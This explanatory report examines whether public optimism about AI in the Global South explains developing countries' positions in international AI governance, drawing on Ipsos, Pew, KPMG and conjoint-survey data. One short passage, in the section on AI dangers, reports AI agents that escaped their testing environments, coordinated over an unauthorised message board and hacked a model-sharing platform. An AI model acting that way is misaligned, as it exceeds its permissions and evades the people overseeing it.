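# Public optimism about AI in the Global South and its governments' positions in international AI governance

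## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

International AI governance consists of the talks, declarations and institutions through which states try to agree on rules for building and using artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the states that take part are developing countries, and hardly any of these countries build the most capable systems. Pollsters tend to find people in developing countries more hopeful about AI than people in rich democracies. Their governments tend to press for access to the technology, help in using it and a share of what it earns, and to give less attention to its gravest dangers. Public optimism may partly explain these positions, but that explanation combines several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

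The contrast was plain at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five four years earlier, according to a UN count cited by the Center on International Cooperation in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 21 September Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal launched by Finland and Norway and signed by 22 leaders, most of them European. Three days later Nigeria's vice-president told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," in a speech that Premium Times printed as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026). But the presidents of Kenya and South Africa had also signed the appeal, so leaders did not divide neatly into a worried Europe and a hopeful South.

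### The causal claim

Read as a causal chain, the claim is that citizens of developing countries are hopeful about AI, and that their governments notice or share that hope and therefore negotiate for access more than for protection.

Surveys of the public bear only on the first link. *Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, charts emerging and developing economies as more optimistic about AI products and services than advanced economies. *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa*, from the African technology news site TechCabal, reports a survey in which 58% of respondents in the Global South expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys, compared with 35% in the Global North. Neither result shows what diplomats do or why. The CSIS chart also suggests a different explanation for governments' positions, because it pairs the optimism with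 low scores on the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which measures digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and legal frameworks. A government whose country lacks data centres and trained engineers has reason to ask for both, whether or not its citizens are optimistic about AI.

The strong version of the claim is that public opinion drives a government's negotiating position. This requires officials to know what citizens think about AI, and the subject to have enough salience (weight when citizens judge their government) that a minister would fear getting it wrong. The claim is testable. If it is true, a country's delegation should start to talk differently when its public turns against AI, and governments with more enthusiastic publics should generally press harder for access than governments with lukewarm ones.

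On the weak version, public opinion only leaves governments free to take a position that they hold for other reasons. For example, a trade ministry might want cheap computing power for economic growth. It can ask for this abroad without facing much opposition at home, because no large group of voters wants AI held back.

The weak version of the claim, that public optimism leaves a government free to put access first, is much easier to believe, but almost too easy. A public that had never heard of the negotiations would leave the government just as free. Optimism helps explain the government's position only if a frightened public would be a real obstacle to putting access first. Polls of hopeful countries can't settle that alone, because they don't show what would happen if the public were frightened.

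Which version is true matters to anyone who hopes to build a safety coalition, meaning a group of states that commit to common limits, tests or oversight for the most capable AI. If public opinion drives governments' positions, building a coalition depends partly on changing minds among the public in cities like Lagos or Dhaka. If opinion only permits those positions, coalition builders need to persuade ministry officials, and their success depends on what they can offer.

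### Whose optimism?

There is a further difficulty with the middle link, because "notice that hope, or share it" covers two different cases. A government that notices its citizens' hope and acts on it is responding to them, but it may not be responding to them at all if its ministers just happen to be hopeful too.

Public opinion and the government's position are easy to confuse in Nigeria's case. In the survey that TechCabal reports, 92% of Nigerians regarded AI tools as important, against 23% of people in France. This seems to fit the line about paranoia, but a person who fears AI could also call it important, and a speech on behalf of the president is evidence of the presidency's views, not the public's. The opinion article *Why the Global South Trusts AI* (2025), in Modern Diplomacy, also mixes the two. It describes public discourse in the Global South as tending "to focus on potential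 rather than peril", and links this to young populations and to "less media-driven panic". But public discourse includes statements by ministers and newspaper columnists, whose views may get more attention than everyone else's.

Ministers can be optimistic about AI for reasons unrelated to public opinion, such as wanting foreign investment or having staked their reputations on a national AI strategy. Public and elite optimism could then both be high without either influencing the other. Years of government enthusiasm could also shape the answers that citizens give pollsters. Knowing whether public or government optimism came first would help to distinguish these cases, as would evidence that negotiators had looked at the polls.

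### The countries

"Global South" means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The term names a political grouping with no fixed membership or official list, though any list would include Bangladesh. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer "Global Majority" for countries of roughly the same regions, and their definition includes a history of economic marginalisation and racial categorisation.

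The G77, by contrast, has a formal membership, which has grown from 77 states in 1964 to more than 130. It is the bloc through which developing countries negotiate together at the United Nations. The country that chairs the group that year can speak for all its members when diplomats negotiate the text of a resolution. The group's boundary is still odd, because Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world per head, is a member, while Mexico left after it joined the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies.

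The term "Global South" covers countries that have little in common on AI. China negotiates alongside the G77 but is also one of the two leading AI powers. Okolo and Raji put its share of the world's AI patents at 69.7%, compared with 14.2% for the United States. India is building substantial AI capabilities. In low-income countries, only 27% of people have access to the internet, compared with 37% in Africa as a whole and 67% worldwide. For governments of countries with so little access, the obstacle to using AI may be the electricity supply or the price of mobile data.

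These countries also differ politically. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from the September session. Argentina's president promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively, out of distrust of state control. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo supported a proposed international fund to build up countries' AI capacity. Sorting speeches into "for AI" and "against AI" would put these two in the same category, even though the leaders differed on how much governments should do and pay for. An average of opinion or policy across "the Global South" may not describe any country in it.

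### The technology and its dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model when it was released in 2026. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) connects its release with a rise in official concern about cybersecurity. Newer models have since overtaken it, so the term now refers to them.

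Catastrophic risk is the danger of very large-scale harm from AI, for example through weapons misuse or loss of human control. On misuse, France argued in the Security Council in September 2026 that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. On loss of control, the Center on International Cooperation recounts an episode from July 2026 that the UN's scientific panel on AI had described. A swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. This security breach was far from a catastrophe, but the fear is that more capable systems with wider access could behave similarly.

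This is a narrow sense of "risk", and many governments use a broader one. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji summarise it, groups risks under four headings: environmental risks, such as electronic waste and strain on water supplies; system-level risks, such as bias and weak data protection; structural risks, such as unemployment; and risks to African values, including misinformation and the erosion of indigenous knowledge. None of the four covers weapons or runaway systems, so a government can discuss AI risk at length without mentioning catastrophe. The structural risks also include the gap in access to AI, which means the African Union counts being left out as a risk.

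### What governments ask for

Capacity-building is help with the skills, computing power, data and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. Cai and Guan, two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, define capacity in practical terms as a country's ability to evaluate models, regulate what its public bodies buy, build datasets and get computing power. They contrast this with merely adding developing countries to a list of signatories, which is easy.

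Benefit-sharing refers to arrangements that pass AI's gains, whether as money, models, computing power or services, to countries that do not build frontier AI. It overlaps with capacity-building, and a single demand can contain both. In one speech to the Assembly, Bangladesh's prime minister asked for skills development, which is capacity-building, and for affordable access to modern technologies, which is closer to benefit-sharing. A country could receive plenty of one and little of the other, since free use of a foreign chatbot, for example, would not teach a regulator how to test it.

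An access framing presents AI governance mainly as a matter of who gets to use, build and profit from AI. The Congolese prime minister used this framing when saying, "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide." A risk framing presents AI governance mainly as a matter of preventing severe harm. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal used it when they called for mandatory testing before companies release a model. The framing gap is the difference in emphasis between governments that lead with access and those that lead with risk.

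"Emphasis" is the right word because hardly anyone argues for safety or development alone. The appeal's signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Counting which governments mention safety and which mention development would therefore show little about their emphasis. It is more informative to look at which demand a speaker puts first and whether they make one a condition of the other.

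### Where governments take their positions

The best-known forum for international AI governance is a series of summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) followed. The host chooses the theme. Bletchley was the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. The move away from safety as the headline theme began in Europe, before any developing country had hosted a summit alone. Chesterman treats the change between Bletchley and Paris as a retreat, and reports that many who went to Paris found something closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI. The fifth summit will meet in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications, in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), names two priorities for it: AI as a driver of prosperity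 for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 member states one vote, which makes it the natural forum for countries left out of other international groups. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the members of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none. Assembly resolutions on AI express what governments are willing to say together, but they do not bind states, and a government gives up little by voting for one.

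The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, within weeks of a G7 summit at Évian. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the executives of frontier AI companies joined the leaders at the table at Évian. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used his Geneva address to appeal for both worldwide controls on AI and wider access to it. The second session of the Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

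Of the UN bodies discussed here, only the Security Council can impose legal obligations on all member states. Five of its fifteen members are permanent and hold a veto, and none of those five is African or Latin American. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The meeting was a briefing, which creates no legal obligations. The sharpest resistance to global rules that the Center on International Cooperation describes came from the United States, whose representative warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

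## How enthusiastic about AI are people in the Global South?

Much of the evidence that people in the Global South are optimistic about AI comes from the Ipsos AI Monitor, a survey that the polling company Ipsos has run every year since 2022. In March and April 2026, Ipsos asked 23,532 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The share who agreed was 85% in China, 80% in India, 77% in Indonesia, 66% in South Africa and 56% in Brazil, compared with 38% in both the United States and Britain.

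These hopeful respondents were often uneasy too. In India, 63% agreed that AI products make them nervous. Since 80% saw more benefits than drawbacks, at least 43% of the Indian sample must have agreed with both. The previous year, Ipsos (2025) found that 65% of Indians were nervous, about the same as in the United States and Canada (64% each), but 65% of Indians also reported excitement, compared with only 38% of Americans.

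A study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, found a similar pattern. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. About half of people in emerging economies thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. In advanced economies, 38% thought so, while 37% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The Indian figures were again among the most favourable. KPMG reports that 76% of people in India were willing to trust AI and 22% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. But worry was common in this study too. Across all 47 countries, 68% of people felt optimistic about AI and 61% felt worried, so many felt both.

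### Pew's face-to-face interviews

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, found much less enthusiasm in early 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes surveys in 25 countries, eight of them developing: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. In all eight, interviewers questioned people face to face, and the samples were meant to represent the whole adult population. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

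"More excited" was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries. The table compares percentages from the two surveys for six countries. The Ipsos figures are from 2026, and the others come from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025).

| Country | Ipsos: AI has more benefits than drawbacks | More excited | More concerned | Equally both | No answer | Had heard "a lot" about AI |
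|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 80 | 16 | 19 | 39 | 26 | 14 |
| Indonesia | 77 | 14 | 32 | 49 | 5 | 18 |
| South Africa | 66 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 10 | 30 |
| Brazil | 56 | 10 | 48 | 37 | 5 | 22 |
| United States | 38 | 10 | 50 | 38 | 1 | 47 |
| Britain | 38 | 13 | 39 | 46 | 2 | 41 |

Brazilians' answers here are almost the same as Americans', although the two differ by 18 points in the Ipsos figures. Of the eight developing countries, Nigeria had the largest share of excited people, at 20%, slightly below Sweden's 22%.

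Across all the countries together, the gap in excitement disappears. The median share of people who were mainly excited about AI is 15% in the eight developing countries and between 15% and 16% in the sixteen richer ones (leaving out Turkey, which fits neither group well). Concern is slightly lower in the developing countries, with a median of about 32%, compared with about 36% in the richer ones.

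The Ipsos and Pew surveys differed in whom they reached, what they asked, and how they handled people who had no opinion. Timing does not explain their disagreement. Ipsos interviewed people from 21 March to 4 April 2025 and Pew from January to late April that year, when the same AI products were in the news.

### Two surveys of India

India shows all three differences. In 2025 Ipsos interviewed about 2,200 Indians, some 1,800 face to face and 400 online. The sample excluded villages, where most Indians live, and covered only urban households in the top three bands of the scale that Indian market researchers use to classify households.

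The two samples differed greatly in their familiarity with AI. Among the urban respondents, 67% said they had a good understanding of what AI is. In Pew's national sample, 14% had heard or read a lot about it, 32% a little and 35% nothing at all, while 19% gave no answer. Among Indians under 35, the share who had heard a lot was only modestly higher, at 19%. The surveys asked different questions, and people may overstate their understanding, but two samples of the same population would be unlikely to differ this much.

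This lack of familiarity probably accounts for many of the 26% of Indians who did not say how AI made them feel, because someone who has never heard of a technology can't be excited or concerned about it. Among Indians who did answer, about 22% were mainly excited, 26% mainly concerned and 53% equally both, so those who were mainly excited were still a minority. About a quarter of adults stated no view that their government could follow.

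Question wording explains much of the remaining difference. Ipsos asks about each statement separately, so a person can agree both that AI is exciting and that it is unnerving. In 2025, 65% of Indians agreed with the first and 65% with the second, so at least 30% agreed with both. On the other questionnaire, those people would naturally have chosen "equally concerned and excited", the most popular answer in India. The two results conflict much less than they appear to from the headline numbers, because an Indian with mixed feelings counts as enthusiastic in a chart of AI's benefits and as undecided in a chart that sets excitement against concern.

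Agree-or-disagree statements can also inflate both reported excitement and nervousness, because some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. People's judgements about benefits and drawbacks can differ from their feelings. A shopkeeper could think that AI does more good than harm overall and still worry about it as much as she looks forward to it.

The interview method also matters. People can tell an interviewer that they don't know, but an online form may make this harder, and an online sample leaves out everyone who is not online. Ipsos interviewed its Indian respondents online in 2026. The share who agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks rose from 67% in 2025 to 80% in 2026, while it barely changed in South Africa (64% to 66%) and Brazil (58% to 56%) and fell in Indonesia (85% to 77%). Some of the Indian rise may reflect a real change of opinion. But about 9% of Indian respondents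 neither agreed nor disagreed in 2025, and about 74% of those who took a side already agreed, so fewer non-answers could explain roughly half of the rise without any change in opinion. The 2025 figure of 67% is safer for urban India, and there is no comparable figure for rural India.

The size of each effect is impossible to pin down, because nobody has put both sets of questions to the same sample of Indians.

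### How far the samples can be trusted elsewhere

In Brazil, Pew found 48% of people mainly concerned about AI and 10% mainly excited, but in the same spring 57% of Ipsos's respondents called AI products exciting and 46% called them unnerving. Missing opinions can't explain the difference, because only 5% of Brazilians gave Pew no answer. Wording must be part of the reason. Sampling is probably another part, because concern in Brazil rises steeply with age. Poushter and colleagues found that 60% of Brazilians aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of those under 35. People with less education were also more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the 25 countries, and people who spent less time online were more likely to be so in many countries. A panel with too few people from these groups will understate concern.

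Ipsos adjusts its results to match each country's census profile. This can correct the share of older people in the results, but not any differences between older people who joined an online panel and those who never go online.

The company is open about this. Its method note sorts countries by how well the sample stands for the adult population under 75:

- In the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and most of the European countries surveyed, Ipsos considers the sample representative. Argentina is the only developing country in this group.
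- In Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand, respondents are more urban, more educated or better off than the population, and Ipsos advises reading the results as the views of the more "connected" segment. The same warning applies to Ireland and Turkey, and Ipsos (2024) also applied it to mainland China.
- India has a category of its own, as a sample of a large part of the urban population.

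A chart of Indonesia and Britain therefore compares an online segment of Indonesia's population with roughly the whole of Britain's. The samples in smaller markets are also small. In 2025, Ipsos interviewed about 500 people in each of Indonesia and South Africa, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Online surveys can miss a very large share of people in Africa, and weighting the answers cannot make up for their absence. Four in ten citizens in the countries that the polling network Afrobarometer covers never use the internet, according to its *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025), and the share is much higher among poorer and less educated people.

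The Melbourne study has the same problem because, according to KPMG, its respondents were members of research panels who filled in a questionnaire online. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of AI data from the Stanford University institute HAI, cautions that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. The skew is visible in the study's figures on use. Four in five respondents in its emerging economies said they used AI regularly, but in Nigeria, one of the study's most enthusiastic countries, 32% of adults told Pew's interviewers that they had heard nothing about AI, and only 17% had heard a lot.

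Bad sampling is unlikely to explain all of the optimism, though. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between emerging and advanced economies held after they controlled for age and education. These controls can't correct for people missing from the panel, but the result suggests that a young graduate in Lagos trusts AI more than one in London. A well-connected sample also doesn't necessarily produce enthusiasm. Ireland's Ipsos sample leans towards urban, educated or affluent people too, but only 48% of Irish respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI in 2025, compared with 70% in both Malaysia and Mexico.

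Argentina provides a third check, with mixed results. In a sample that Ipsos considers representative, 57% saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, well above the 42% in the United States. Only 43% were excited about AI products, slightly fewer than in Germany. One country can't settle the matter, but these results fit the other evidence that internet users in developing countries are more hopeful about AI than people in rich countries, and that the difference shrinks when surveys cover more of the population and ask about feelings instead of benefits.

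All these questions concern the AI people encounter in products, at work and in daily life. Liking a translation app doesn't show what someone thinks about whether the most capable models could escape human control, and these surveys provide little evidence on whether people who are hopeful about AI also want strict rules.

### Is the mood changing?

Indians' nervousness about AI rose 14 points from 2024 to 2025, which Stanford HAI reports as the sharpest rise of any country in the Ipsos data, while their excitement rose by only two. This change is harder to attribute to survey method than the jump in 2026, because Ipsos used the same mix of face-to-face and online interviews in India in 2024 and 2025.

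Measuring from 2024 exaggerates the rise, however. The nervous share was 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, so it rose seven points over two years. The share of Indians who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI products made them nervous also fell, from 18% in 2024, twice the average across countries, to about 10% in 2025. Among those who took a side, nervousness rose by about ten points between 2024 and 2025, from 62% to 72%.

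The share who found AI products exciting rose by two points, but the share who disagreed rose by six, from 20% to 26%. As more urban Indians formed an opinion about AI, many of the new opinions were unfavourable. In 2026, 63% were nervous, which suggests that the unease has lasted, though the comparison is loose because the survey switched to online interviews.

Two surveys from September 2026 again show that the results depend heavily on the question asked. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in a survey by Gallup, an American polling company, positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Very few countries, rich or poor, were therefore sceptical overall, although *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in the West. Pew's survey, also of 37 countries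 and published five days before Gallup's, found a mixture of concern and excitement, with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

*More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect AI to cut jobs than people in middle-income countries. Pew's earlier figures showed almost no gap in excitement about AI. The gap between richer and poorer countries therefore seems to be wider in what people expect AI to do to the economy than in how they feel about having more of it around them.

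### The countries without polls

Most developing countries do not appear in any of these comparisons. Together, the 2025 surveys by Ipsos and Pew and the Melbourne study covered four of the African Union's 55 members: Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. They covered no island state in the Caribbean or the Pacific. In South and Southeast Asia, they covered India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but not Bangladesh, Pakistan, the Philippines or Vietnam, which each have around 100 million people or more. In Latin America, they left out Bolivia, Ecuador and almost all of Central America.

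Together the three surveys covered nineteen developing countries, even counting China, Singapore and two rich Gulf states, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. That is a small fraction of the number in the G77. None of the nineteen is a low-income country, so the evidence about "poorer countries" comes from middle-income ones, mostly the larger and better-connected among them.

Smaller studies are beginning to fill the gap. In 2026 the charity Restless Development and researchers at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35. Alongside Kenya, India and Nigeria, the survey covered Angola, Nepal, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, with Britain for comparison. According to the researchers' account in Stuff (2026), a South African technology site, nearly 80% of participants expected AI to improve their education and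 learning, and half expected it to improve their work and economic prospects. Depending on the country, between 32% and 50% were concerned about what it would do to their income.

The young people in the survey who used AI most often tended to worry about it most, especially about who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. If that holds more widely, optimism may not simply grow as access spreads. But the survey had fewer than 200 participants per country on average, all of them young, and two-thirds used AI every day. They can hardly be typical of countries where many people struggle to pay for mobile data, and the results don't show what older people think.

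There is no good measure of public opinion on AI in most of the countries whose governments ask for access to it at the United Nations. For example, none of these four surveys covers the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than 100 million people and whose prime minister backed an international fund for AI capacity.

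## Do enthusiastic publics want weaker safety rules?

People can like a technology and still want governments to regulate it strictly. A frequent flyer may enjoy air travel and want strict rules on aircraft maintenance, partly because she flies so often. Public enthusiasm can explain why governments give less attention to AI's gravest dangers only if enthusiastic citizens also care less about safety, or are at least willing to give some of it up. A public that wanted access and strict rules equally would explain why its government asks for computing power, but not why it talks less about risk.

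The most direct evidence comes from a December 2025 survey experiment. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They first asked whether AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was above the midpoint of 4 in every country, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with South Africa at 5.07 and Brazil at 5.28. Respondents could agree that AI needs regulation without giving anything up, so the main part of the survey made them choose.

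### How the experiment worked

A conjoint experiment shows people pairs of invented options whose features vary at random, and asks which they prefer. The researchers then work out from many choices how much each feature matters. In this case the options were proposals for regulating AI, and a typical pair looked like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose is to strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
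| Who develops the rules | government authorities | technology firms |
| Level | national | international |

Someone who picks the first proposal might want safety, trust governments or prefer national rules, and a single choice can't show which. But across all 128,151 pairs, safety appeared as often with governments as with firms, and as often with national rules as with international ones, so the effects of the other features average out. Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

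Across the seven countries, people chose a proposal 12.5 percentage points more often when its purpose was safety than when it was innovation (about 56% against 44%). In about three of every seven pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so these figures understate the preference for safety over innovation. When the purposes differed, people must have picked the safety proposal roughly 61% of the time. The other two features each made a difference of only about three points.

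### Where enthusiasm seems to matter

Results differ widely by country. The middle column below shows the approximate share who chose safety when the two proposals had different purposes, calculated from each gap.

| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Chose safety in a direct contest | International over national rules (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 69% | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% | 4.2 |
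| United States | 16.8 | 65% | 0.4 (not significant) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 53% | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | 51% | −4.0 |

No public preferred innovation to safety. But the ranking gives the causal claim some support, because the preference for safety was weakest in China and India, where people are most positive about AI in the Ipsos figures, and among the strongest in Britain and the United States. South Africa fits less well. Its Ipsos respondents were also hopeful, yet its preference for safety was close to the American one. Seven countries are also too few to establish a pattern. China and India both have large AI sectors and are at earlier stages of economic development, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there may want growth driven by technology for these reasons.

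India's estimate is also the second least certain of the seven, after South Africa's. Only 5% of the Indian respondents had little education, so the survey company gave some of their answers up to 17 times the average weight to match the population. With these weights, the plausible range for India runs from just below zero to about six points. The preference for safety becomes statistically significant in both India and China when the answers are not weighted.

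Inattention may also have diluted the Indian result. One survey question told respondents to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 53% of Indians failed to do so, the highest share in any country. But even if all of them chose proposals at random, the gap among the Indians who passed would be only about six points, still smaller than Brazil's. Indians in this panel did put safety first less strongly than people in most of the other countries.

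The same pattern appears among individuals. People who saw AI as a risk to society favoured safety over innovation more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity. This suggests that preferences could change as worry grows. In Brazil, the share of people who felt worried about AI rose from 49% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to the full report of the Melbourne study, KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025).

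People's views of how risky AI is have little to do with whether they want it regulated at all. The correlation was only 0.11, so one accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. After Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for country, age, education and other differences, support for regulation was lowest among people who thought AI was neither an opportunity nor a risk, not among enthusiasts. China had both the most optimistic respondents and the highest average support for regulation, but Chinese respondents also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which may reflect a habit of giving high ratings.

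So hopeful publics still seem to put safety ahead of innovation, though by a smaller margin, and they don't reject rules altogether. Even the less popular kinds of proposal received average ratings above the midpoint.

### What the choices left out

"Safety" in this experiment meant protection from familiar harms. The introductory texts mentioned lost jobs, biased policing, invasions of privacy and weapons that operate with little human oversight, but not engineered pandemics or the loss of control over a highly capable model. Someone who wants protection from facial recognition may have no opinion on limits for frontier AI.

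The experiment's proposals also didn't include wider access to AI through cheaper computing power, free models or training for engineers, and none stated what safety would cost. A Brazilian who preferred safety to "technological innovation" might still have given up some safety for a better clinic or a new data centre. Developing countries' governments discuss something closer to this kind of trade-off in international talks, and the results don't show how their citizens would choose.

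The respondents came from online panels, and only 4% of the South Africans among them had little schooling. Gaps like this make the national estimates rougher, but they probably don't explain the preference for safety, which was about the same size or slightly larger without survey weights.

### Officials may care less about safety than their citizens

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller among the elite group. Ministers and diplomats mostly belong to that group, so if the difference holds for them, a government could give safety less weight than its citizens would, and public opinion would poorly explain its position.

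The comparison is suggestive at best. The researchers had not planned it in advance, and it includes no officials. It also combines seven countries with very different samples. In India, 48% of respondents had high incomes, compared with 13% in Germany, so the elite group probably contained many Indians. Part of the gap may therefore reflect nationality rather than social position.

### Wanting more regulation and trusting the regulator

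Other surveys ask about regulation without making people choose. The Carleton-CIGI-Ipsos survey covered 13,515 internet users in 16 countries in February and March 2025. *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) reports that 76% of respondents in Africa trusted AI, compared with 31% in North America, and that 86% in Africa and 80% in North America agreed that their government needed to do more to regulate it. Respondents in Africa were thus much more likely to trust AI and also slightly more likely to want more regulation.

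"Africa" here means about 1,000 internet users in Kenya and South Africa. Hampson and colleagues, in *Ipsos Global Survey* (2025), think people accept new technology because they believe good governance will hold someone accountable for it. There are simpler explanations, such as a tendency to agree with any statement. Whether people want their government to "do more" also depends on how much they think it already does. A Kenyan and a German could want the same level of regulation, but only the Kenyan might think her government was far from reaching it.

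*Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (AlgoSoc, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, South Africa, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. People in all six countries rejected giving technology companies a free hand and wanted governments to decide when AI is safe, but they wanted regulation only for high-risk systems. This preference is compatible with strict rules for frontier AI if people count it as high-risk.

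Enthusiasm could still weaken the pressure on governments. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies were more likely than people in advanced economies to consider existing regulation and safeguards adequate. This doesn't directly contradict the African figures, since someone can find today's safeguards adequate and want more as AI spreads. But people who are satisfied with current safeguards are less likely to complain when their government puts access to AI first.

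Trust in the regulator could have a similar effect. Poushter and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the percentage who had some or a lot of trust in each.

| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
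| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Argentina | 33 | 31 | 35 | 39 |

In India, 89% of adults expressed trust, the highest share in the survey. Only 46% had heard even a little about AI, so at least 43% expressed trust although they had heard nothing about AI or didn't say whether they had. Many were probably expressing confidence in the Indian state rather than a view about AI policy. A government with that much trust could use it to introduce strict rules as easily as to expand access to AI.

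In 19 of the 25 countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, people who were excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Brazil, 48% of people who were mainly excited trusted their country to do so, compared with 33% of those who were mainly concerned. But Poushter and colleagues found no statistically significant link in India, Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa.

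People who trust their government don't always want it to write the rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Indian and South African respondents had no clear preference between governments and technology firms for this role, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms. In most countries, especially India and South Africa, respondents had more confidence in technology companies than in their government. Rules that depend on a capable national regulator may therefore be less popular in these countries than the general support for safety suggests.

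### Support for international rules

In Brazil, India and South Africa, people preferred international to national rules by 4.6 to 7 points. These were the three largest gaps in the experiment, though their margins of error overlap with those for Germany and Britain. In India, the preference for international rules was clearer than the preference for safety. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare.

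In Pew's survey, only 46% of Nigerians trusted their own country to regulate AI, while more than 70% trusted each of the three foreign powers. This gives little reason to expect Nigerians to resist outside rules on principle, though trusting a foreign power to regulate AI is not the same as supporting a treaty.

A second conjoint experiment directly tested preferences for the design of international agreements. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a set of preliminary slides by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, describes a survey of 45,135 people in Britain, China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States between June and August 2024. The hypothetical agreements varied in how many countries took part (40, 80, 120 or 160), which problem they addressed, how they were enforced and who wrote the proposal. Respondents' strongest preference was for broad participation. They also wanted some form of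 enforcement, and preferred UN leadership to leadership by the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil together.

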